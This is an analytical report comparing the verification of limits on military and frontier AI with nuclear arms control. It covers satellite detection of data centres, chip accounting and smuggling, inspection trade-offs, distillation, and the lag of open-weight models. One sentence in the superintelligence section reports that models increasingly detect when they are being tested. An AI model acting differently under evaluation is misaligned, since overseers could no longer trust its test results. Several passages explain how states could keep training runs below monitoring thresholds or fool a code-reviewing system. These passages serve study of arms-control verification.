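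North Korea showed how well a uranium enrichment plant can be hidden. In November 2010, its officials took Siegfried Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, into a hall at Yongbyon that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. Yongbyon was the country's main nuclear site, and American satellites had photographed it for decades. Analysts could see the building but could not tell from the images what was inside.

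Assembling the bomb is even harder to observe, because a country can do it in small laboratories. Allison and Herzog explain that monitors have therefore concentrated on the production of fissile material. Every bomb needs this material, so a country that cannot make or obtain it in secret cannot build a bomb in secret either.

Allison and Herzog worry that detection will become less reliable. AI models and 3D printing could shrink the visible part of a weapons programme, while detection has tended to improve in bursts after a crisis, such as the discovery in Iraq. They illustrate this with an index that subtracts the world's ability to detect from a proliferator's ability to hide, starting at 20 for hiding and 50 for detecting. They chose those scores themselves to reflect expert opinion, so the index quantifies their worry but is not evidence for it.

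### How much equipment a large training run needs

Training an advanced AI model takes far more power than enriching uranium for one bomb. The number of chips depends on the size of the training run, the speed of each chip and the time available:

chips needed = total operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds)

Suppose a government wants to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and the run lasts 90 days, the government needs about 32,000 chips. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site uses about 45 megawatts (MW), roughly 1,500 times as much as the centrifuge plant.

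The assumed speed is cautious for the Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022. *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to how it studies data centres, gives the H100 a theoretical speed of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, the format that most of the largest training runs now use. The example assumes only a fifth of that. Chips never reach their theoretical speed, partly because they wait for data from one another, but 40% is a reasonable target. At 40%, the same run needs about 16,000 H100s and 22 MW.

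The power figure is slightly high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Newer chips reduce the total further. Nvidia's B200, the generation after the H100, is more than twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic but uses less than twice the power. About 7,000 B200s could finish the run in 90 days on roughly 14 MW.

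A government could also spread the original 32,000-chip run over a year instead of 90 days, which would require only about 8,000 H100s and 11 MW. The delay would be a serious disadvantage in a race, but it would matter less to a state that cared more about secrecy than speed.

### What a data centre looks like from above

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment for removing it usually stands on the roof or around the building. Epoch AI looks for this equipment, along with rows of backup generators and a substation connecting the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that a warehouse can have the same large flat roof but is more likely to have trucks and loading bays around its edges.

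Cooling equipment also reveals roughly how much power a site uses. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this it estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit document. The method can fail badly if analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, for example, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It says its estimates of the power used by computing equipment should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

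Analysts can also use satellite photographs to check what companies say about their own sites. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis with public announcements, and found that the images did not always match the announcements. Thermal images might also show whether a finished site is running. SatVu, a satellite company, claims that its images can do this at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to DataCentreNews UK. SatVu has a commercial interest in the claim, but it is plausible because thousands of working chips give off a lot of heat.

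Researchers outside government have found much of the world's AI equipment in this way. Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 15% of global AI compute in November 2025 (404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). By August 2026 the map included 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia (Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*). In December Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a range of 30% to 79%. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and can also use spies, so they probably know where most of the large sites are.

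These results are less useful for judging how well a search would find hidden sites in China. Most of the sites on Epoch AI's map are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments often put building permits online. Epoch AI uses this information to find data centres and correct its estimates, but it would have none of it for a secret military site.

Even a commercial data centre can look unremarkable from outside. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling fans, yet such a data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

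### Smaller and hidden sites

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the program found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed every site below. The paper uses 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, as the threshold below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. However, this single test included only four sites below 10 MW, and agencies with better images might be able to detect smaller sites reliably.

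AI data centres look more like ordinary buildings as they get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with common air-conditioning units.

The table scales the training example up and down to show which runs a satellite search would probably detect. Every row assumes H100s running for 90 days at the same speed and power as in the original example.

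| Operations in the run | Chips | Power | Would satellites find the site if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW | Almost certainly |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | Probably |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Doubtful |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | Very unlikely |

Some proposed international limits on AI training runs are well below the size satellites could detect. Koopmanschap and Barten list one proposal to ban runs above 10^25 operations and another to ban them above 10^24. Governments would need other ways to detect violations of either.

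Electricity records could help identify data centres, which use power steadily day and night, unlike most offices. But an outside government would need the utility's cooperation or a way to steal its records. It would also have to rule out other steady users, such as cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 of these mines in the United States, some of which use as much as 500 MW.

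A state that tried to hide a site would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 32,000-chip example falls inside that range. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests tracing the many specialised parts that data centres need besides chips, since suppliers keep records. It also says satellite images and public information would probably be of limited use against a well-hidden site with strong security.

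A government might instead divide a large training run among several modest sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could be used this way, so monitors might have to watch all of them. This is still a future problem at the largest scale. The biggest successful decentralised run so far used about 0.1% of the compute of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

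### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centres. Advanced chips come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors could therefore start at the factory and follow each chip to its destination.

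*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity number and recording each transfer until it is destroyed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry backed by audits. Both schemes resemble the accounts that countries keep of nuclear material under IAEA safeguards.

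Without a registry, researchers have to work from sales figures and company accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could leave only about a million unaccounted for.

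These figures are less useful to the United States than they look. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and the estimate leaves China's chips, which Washington most wants to follow, in the untraced group. China also makes its own AI chips. American satellites can photograph a Chinese chip factory, but its output is much harder to judge from outside.

Smuggling makes counts of a rival's chips less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. It drew on indictments and news investigations for evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and of dealers reselling them inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so each kind of evidence gives a separate estimate of the same trade.

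The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates is about 1.3 million H100s, or forty times the number in the training example. An outside analyst could have a good estimate of the smuggling trade and still miss enough chips for dozens of large training runs. Epoch AI's middle estimate is about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total near two million H100s, twice the rough figure Zakaria gave in ChinaTalk's October interview. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington should monitor cloud companies more closely because the estimates vary so widely, and expresses hope that the government already has a better secret estimate.

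Chip accounting would improve greatly if both governments cooperated. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would find nearly all existing chips and move them to sites that each could audit. The group estimates that they could find 98.5% of the chips. The missing 1.5% of 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips, enough for nine runs of 10^26 operations at once. The estimate assumes that both governments want the search to succeed.

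### Spies and public records

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) defines national technical means for AI as anything a country can do alone, without the other side granting access. Besides photographs and sales records, the United States and China can use human sources and intercepted communications, which can reveal what a photograph of a roof cannot, such as the purpose of a building or the results of a training run.

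The spread of commercial data centres gives spies more opportunities. American and Chinese companies sometimes rent space in the same building, and Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that an intruder could plant a device near a rival's servers without having to hack into them. Either country could do this to the other, though it is much less likely to help with a military site that has no other tenants.

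Public records are useful too, even in China. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified 856 organisations with a stake in the country's AI data centres. At least 88 had documented ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. Strider sells such intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in showing how much its methods can find. The report is still good evidence that outsiders can trace some military connections, but it cannot show how much of a given data centre the military uses.

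American openness probably makes it easier for China to watch American AI than for the United States to watch China's. Dean Rusk complained in 1965 that the same openness helped Moscow. A Chinese analyst can read American building permits, company reports and research papers, while an American analyst has less to read about Chinese sites. A Chinese engineer who talked to a foreign government would also take a much greater risk than an American who talked to a reporter.

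Detection matters for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relies on the threat of sabotage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that this kind of deterrence is stable only if each country can see much of what the others are doing. They think visibility is probably high now, while leading models need many thousands of chips, but that it could fall. A country that suspected its rival of hiding a programme might attack a harmless data centre, or start a secret programme of its own.

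### What a known data centre does not reveal

Finding a data centre does not show what it is computing. The same chips can train a chatbot one week and a system for finding submarines the next. The site's power use may show that its chips are busy, but Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to identify the workload this way if the operator were trying to mislead observers. Epoch AI often cannot tell who is renting the machines, even at commercial sites it has studied closely.

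Reactors are easier to assess from outside than data centres. Analysts can use a reactor's heat to estimate how much plutonium it could have made, and from that the maximum number of bombs. They can also calculate the most computation a data centre could have done, but that computation could have been used for anything from translating documents to planning air strikes. Inspectors might be able to narrow down the possible uses if the owner let them in.

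Some military AI does not need a large data centre. A program that picks out vehicles in drone footage takes a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations to train, so a country could develop it on a few ordinary servers. Better algorithms make detection harder by reducing the compute needed for a given ability. A new algorithm may be only a few pages of mathematics and code, and a country can test it at small scale before building anything that a satellite could photograph.

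A country that steals a trained model, or downloads an open one, skips the huge training run that would be visible from outside. It still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than training took, unless it wants to run a great many copies. By contrast, a country that steals a bomb design still has to make or obtain fissile material.

Even if a spy obtained a complete copy of a rival's military AI, analysts would still be unsure how it would behave in a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says that researchers have nothing comparable to the tools of nuclear verification for detecting an AI system's possible harms in advance. Methods for studying a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

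## Could inspectors verify limits on military AI without exposing secrets?

Inspectors could verify some limits on AI without learning much else, but probably not the limits that would most affect armed forces. They could work out a data centre's computing capacity by counting its chips. But to find out what the chips have been used for, or whether a drone can attack without a human's permission, they would have to examine software that its owner has good reasons to hide.

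### What else an inspector sees

A government can prove that a military base holds no forbidden weapons by letting its rival's inspectors search it. But the inspectors will also learn where the radars and fuel tanks are, which would help their side attack the base. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control.

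In Coe and Vaynman's model, arms control agreements fail when inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also give the inspecting side a military advantage that it would use instead of keeping its word. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could always reach an agreement that left both better off, however tempting it was to cheat. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete in their view because a government can remove that fear by giving inspectors enough access.

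Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Saddam's refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. If China or the United States refused to open an AI laboratory, its rival would find the refusal just as hard to interpret.

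Governments hide weakness as well as strength. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed what the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". An army whose AI worked worse than its rivals believed would have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

### How much detection is enough

Suppose a government gains G if it cheats without being noticed, and loses L if its rival catches it in time to respond. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating is worth on average

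(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating does not pay when this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ G ÷ (G + L)

Inspectors need at least a 75% chance of catching a cheat if G is three times L, and at least a 50% chance if G and L are equal.

Inspectors also have to catch cheating in time. If they have a 20% chance each month of noticing a secret programme, they will catch one that takes a year about 93% of the time, but one that takes three months only 49% of the time. This helps explain why the great naval powers could limit battleships by treaty in 1922 and 1930 without any inspections. As Coe and Vaynman point out, shipyards took years to build a battleship and usually did so in the open, so spies had plenty of time to notice. By contrast, engineers may need only weeks to adapt an existing AI model to a new military use.

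The harm from exposing secrets can rule out an agreement. Suppose that each government gains 30 from undetected cheating, loses 10 if caught, and values the agreement at 8 before subtracting the harm from what inspectors might learn. To deter cheating, the governments need a 75% chance of detection. Satellites and spies provide 30%, so inspections must add 45 percentage points.

If every ten percentage points of extra detection exposes secrets worth 1, each government loses 4.5 from the 45 extra points needed, and the agreement is still worth signing. If every ten points exposes secrets worth 2, each government loses 9, which is more than the agreement is worth. The governments could then accept at most 40 extra points, bringing detection to 70%, and a government would still gain by cheating. They would have no agreement worth signing, even though both would be better off if neither armed.

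In this example, fairly small changes would make an agreement possible. If better satellites raised detection from 30% to 40%, the burden of inspections would be 7 and both governments would gain. If the parties chose a limit where cheating gained only 10, they would need only 50% detection and the burden would be 4. The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure G or L for AI with any confidence. But negotiators can try to change each of these quantities, and in the 1980s they reduced the burden of inspection.

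### The neutron test

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many were on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that worked on stealth and radar. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

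The United States later proposed a much narrower plan that would give its inspectors close access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Inspectors also measured radiation. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that looked the same from outside. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, which nuclear warheads give off and which pass through a missile's container. The readings differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. Inspectors could identify the missile without opening it or learning how its warhead worked.

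The whole system was less thorough than the original American proposal, and Washington understood that Moscow could hide some violations. It accepted this because the chance of detection still seemed high enough.

Soviet leaders also changed their minds. According to Coe and Vaynman, they concluded that their generals had opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet military power. This complicates the theory, because officials may plead secrecy when they have little worth protecting. Some of the conflict between transparency and security may therefore disappear once political leaders question what their armed forces tell them.

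### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two variables explain much of why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. The first is distinguishability. If a military use looks like a civilian one, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, a close look at one use can reveal secrets about many others.

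| Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Example | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | Narrowly | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits with several kinds of monitoring |
| With difficulty | Narrowly | Nuclear technology | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Easily | Widely | Warships | Limits checked by each side's own intelligence |
| With difficulty | Widely | Cyber weapons | No limits |

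The same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to tell which it is doing. States can tolerate this because inspecting a reactor reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West Germany's nuclear plants, but they did not mention any wider military danger.

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 29 episodes in the history of 24 weapons technologies. In five of these, the technology was both hard to distinguish and widely used. Only one of the five produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

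They expect military AI to belong to the same group. Any sign that a program has a military purpose would probably lie deep in its code, and governments would hesitate to show code that might also reveal how other weapons or commercial products work. This argument is persuasive about AI as a whole, but it is a forecast, not a result of their tests. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, as most military AI does. Governments would also negotiate particular limits rather than limits on AI as a whole, and some limits would be easier to inspect than others.

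### A cap on training size

Governments could agree to cap the compute used to train any one AI model. If the cap were 10^26 operations, inspectors could clear a small data centre by counting its chips, without seeing any code. A thousand Nvidia H100s running for a year at their full theoretical speed could do about 6 × 10^25 operations, so the site could not break the cap in that time unless its owner combined it with others.

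Inspectors could not clear a large site so easily. A data centre with 32,000 H100s could in theory do twenty times the capped amount of computation in a year. Its owner might have used the chips legally, to answer customers' questions or train many small models, but inspectors would need evidence of this.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests software that would identify what kind of work a machine was doing from its power and memory use. Cloud companies already offer similar tools for detecting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Such software may be able to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, if the owner does not disguise the work. Inspectors could also ask to see the code for every large training run. They would learn much more, but this would expose what AI companies most want to protect.

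Even a simple record of how busy a military data centre's chips were could warn a rival that an operation was about to begin. The two governments might therefore exempt any military site too small to break the cap.

A cap on training size is probably the easiest AI limit to inspect, provided monitors already know where most of the chips are. But it would restrict only the largest models, not the small targeting programs that armies also want.

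### A ban on a kind of research

A research ban could cover smaller programs. For example, two governments might forbid work on software that lets groups of drones choose their own targets. Inspectors would then have to find out what scientists were working on, which they cannot do by counting chips.

AI research can require very little equipment. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Larger experiments would be easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a big one.

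Inspectors would therefore rely heavily on people and records. Scher lists 28 ways of checking or supporting a ban. Inspectors could interview researchers, ask laboratories to register their plans in advance, or keep auditors on site, as the American nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978. Governments could also reward whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance leading AI systems, few enough to make such methods plausible.

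Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce research on leading AI systems to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. The estimate is more believable for companies and universities than for weapons laboratories, because a government that secretly ordered forbidden research would not prosecute its own scientists for doing it and would probably prosecute anyone who told the inspectors.

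The closest equivalent to the neutron test is to have another AI system review a laboratory's code. The reviewing system would report, for instance, that it had found a forbidden training method, without showing the code to a human inspector. Inspectors testing a missile knew it was in front of them, but inspectors reviewing software would have to make sure that the laboratory had handed over all its code and that nobody had found a way to fool the reviewing system. Each government would also want proof that the system was not secretly copying the code for the other side.

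Interviews and reports from insiders will become less useful if AI systems take over most of the research. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any scientists, so there would be few people to interview or to report it. Governments could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could ethically monitor people, but only on machines they knew about.

### Human control over weapons

A rule of human control forbids a weapon from attacking without a person's approval. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country would find it very hard to check that the other was complying with such a rule, whether it covered nuclear weapons or ordinary drones.

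Inspectors could look at a drone's control station and radio link, read the written orders for its use, and watch a trial in which the drone did not fire without a command. This would be good evidence about the software installed that day, but a technician could load a different version an hour later without changing how the drone looks.

Armies could also keep an electronic record of each approval and show it to inspectors after a suspicious attack. The record would have to be hard to forge. It would also have to be detailed, because an officer with ten seconds to consider each target may be approving whatever the computer recommends. But that detail would show a rival what the army's sensors could see and how quickly its officers chose targets. It might also show when their radio links failed, which would help an enemy jam them.

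Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when governments cannot verify limits on what AI can do, they should try to regulate how states behave, since outsiders can observe the effects of an action. They accept that a government could then respond only after the damage was done. Regulating behavior would work better for a ban on attacking satellites, for example, than for a rule that humans must approve strikes, because a missile does the same damage whether or not a person approved its launch.

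A rule that nobody can verify may still hold if nobody gains much by breaking it. Leaders already have strong reasons to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands. They may gain almost nothing by breaking a rule that requires this, or even lose by it, so the rule needs little or no inspection. But a drone that must ask permission by radio is useless when the enemy jams the signal, so an army at war could gain a great deal by removing the requirement. Promises of human control are therefore most believable for nuclear launch and much less believable for ordinary combat, where most attacks would take place.

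### Would a superintelligence project be easier to inspect?

Some researchers want governments to agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they are much more hopeful about an agreement on superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which satellites could find. They also argue that no army or economy can depend on such a system before it exists, and that governments could protect military secrets by keeping the computers that train the largest models away from those the armed forces use every day.

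This kind of separation has helped before. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space rockets and its missiles, which made a proposed missile freeze hard to verify. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets still used large, well-known launch sites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this difference helped the United States drop its demand for inspections and agree to limits.

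Separate sites for military and civilian AI would probably help too, but a government could still do forbidden training at the military site that inspectors had agreed not to enter. Monitors might reduce this risk by counting the chips that went in through the gate, much as inspectors checked missiles coming out of the Soviet factory.

Size is also a poor way to recognise a superintelligence project, because companies train commercial models in the largest data centres too. Inspectors need to judge how capable the finished model will be, but Scher says that nobody can yet set a reliable upper limit on a model's abilities. Models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

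They also argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because racing is so dangerous that neither government would want to do it alone. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine.

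This conclusion depends heavily on the value of winning. Suppose a government believed it could control a superintelligence and valued winning the race at 20. It would gain 10 by cheating undetected, and lose 9 if it were caught and both sides then raced. By the earlier formula, inspectors would need a 53% chance of catching it. The congressional commission that in 2024 recommended an American race to advanced AI presumably thought winning was worth much more than 2.

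## How fast does AI capability spread compared with nuclear capability?

Sixty-one years passed between the first country's nuclear test and the eighth's. AI capability spreads much faster. In 2026, developers released models that anyone could download and that roughly matched the best closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) from two to seven months earlier. The United States and China would gain little by promising to keep a capability from countries that will have it within a year.

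### Eight countries in sixty-one years

| Country | First nuclear test | Years since the previous country's first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 3.1 |
| France | February 1960 | 7.4 |
| China | October 1964 | 4.7 |
| India | May 1974 | 9.6 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 24.0 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 8.4 |

Israel does not appear because it has never acknowledged a test, although most experts think it had a bomb by about 1967. South Africa built its six bombs without announcing a test.

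The dates of first nuclear tests are only a rough guide to how hard it was to build a bomb. Pakistan could probably have tested in the 1980s, and several rich countries could have built a bomb but chose not to. Still, no government that wanted a bomb got one quickly. Even with Soviet help, China needed nine years from its decision in 1955.

Making fissile material has usually been a bigger obstacle to building a nuclear weapon than designing one. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no access to classified information to design a bomb from published sources. By 1967 they had a credible design for a plutonium weapon, though they had no plutonium to build it. The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its money on plants to make fissile material and about 4% on Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb.

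Fissile material has become easier to make, but slowly. The gaseous diffusion plants that the United States used for most of the Cold War consumed about 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit of enrichment work, compared with about 50 in a modern centrifuge plant. Engineers took decades to make that reduction, and centrifuges are still difficult to build.

### How AI capability travels

AI researchers publish a great deal that a weapons programme would keep secret. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a public paper. Nuclear physicists also published openly at first, and announced the discovery of fission in 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, but Katja Grace, whose work Hatz reviews, considers his success limited or ambiguous at best. Secrecy could also alert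 a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a bomb.

Unpublished know-how spreads when the people who have it change jobs or countries. Qian Xuesen helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, came under suspicion as a communist, and left in 1955 for China, where he led the missile programme. AI engineers in California are not allowed to take their employer's documents to a competitor, but they can usually take their experience, because the state does not enforce most non-compete agreements.

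In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, so that it acquires some of the strong model's abilities. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American developer Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy. China dismissed the claims as "unfounded accusations" about a common technique, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Anthropic competes with the companies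 it accuses, but three government agencies have now made similar claims.

Distillation saves a developer work without replacing ordinary training. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), they would total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek, one of the accused companies, trained its V3 model on nearly 15 trillion, roughly 900 times as many. The copied answers may still be very valuable, because the copier can choose questions that teach difficult skills, but it must start with a capable model of its own.

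Distillation also requires the other model's answers. A company that sells its model to the public cannot easily keep those answers from rivals, who can buy records of other customers' conversations, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) explains. An army that runs a model only on its own closed network gives its rival no answers to copy.

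Outsiders often can't tell copying from independent discovery. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid the full reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked in a similar way, and published its training method. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek used distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, to help build R1. Other laboratories have since made the published method work, so DeepSeek had clearly learned a method that works, whatever the source of some of its data. OpenAI had also shown that such a model was possible, just as the American bomb had shown Soviet scientists that implosion worked.

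A thief who takes a model's weights gets all its abilities at once. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and could be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download.

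The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, expects that key AI ideas would leak about as fast as atomic secrets did, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind. The rate is uncertain because his evidence comes from one wartime programme. Leaks would probably matter more for AI, because whoever stole the ideas would not also have to make plutonium.

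Most countries will never need to steal a strong AI model, because companies publish the weights of such models themselves and cannot take them back afterwards.

### How far behind are the open models?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, using an index that combines scores on many benchmark tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. That threshold is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's score itself to be higher.

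Epoch AI gives two reasons why the real gap between open and closed models may be larger than it estimates. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so if anything the gap had widened slightly.

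The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it.

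AISI also had the models try to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it used few such networks, and none had active defenders. The testers also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

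In 2025 AISI had found open models six to ten months behind closed ones in hacking ability, so open models appear to have been catching up. But two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that open models will match them as quickly. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months on a separate index of hacking ability. Lyptus Research, which measures the length of hacking tasks a model can complete, found a gap of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

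The smallest recent figure for the lag comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures it on the day an open model's weights are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. Release-day figures give the lag at its shortest, whereas Epoch AI's average includes the time between releases.

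The choice of test can matter even more. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning problems, finds that the same model had only just matched GPT-4, then more than a year old. A single figure for the lag therefore deserves little confidence, though recent estimates agree that it is months rather than years. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag in general ability at four to eight months in December 2025.

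These estimates also give a rough idea of how far China trails the United States, since the strongest open models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. However, Chinese companies or the Chinese army may have better models that they have not published.

### The falling threshold

Suppose that the United States and China stopped all open-weight releases, and that nobody could steal or distil their models. Other countries could still train their own. They would need less compute each year to reach the same level, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then

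chips needed after t years = chips needed today ÷ r^t

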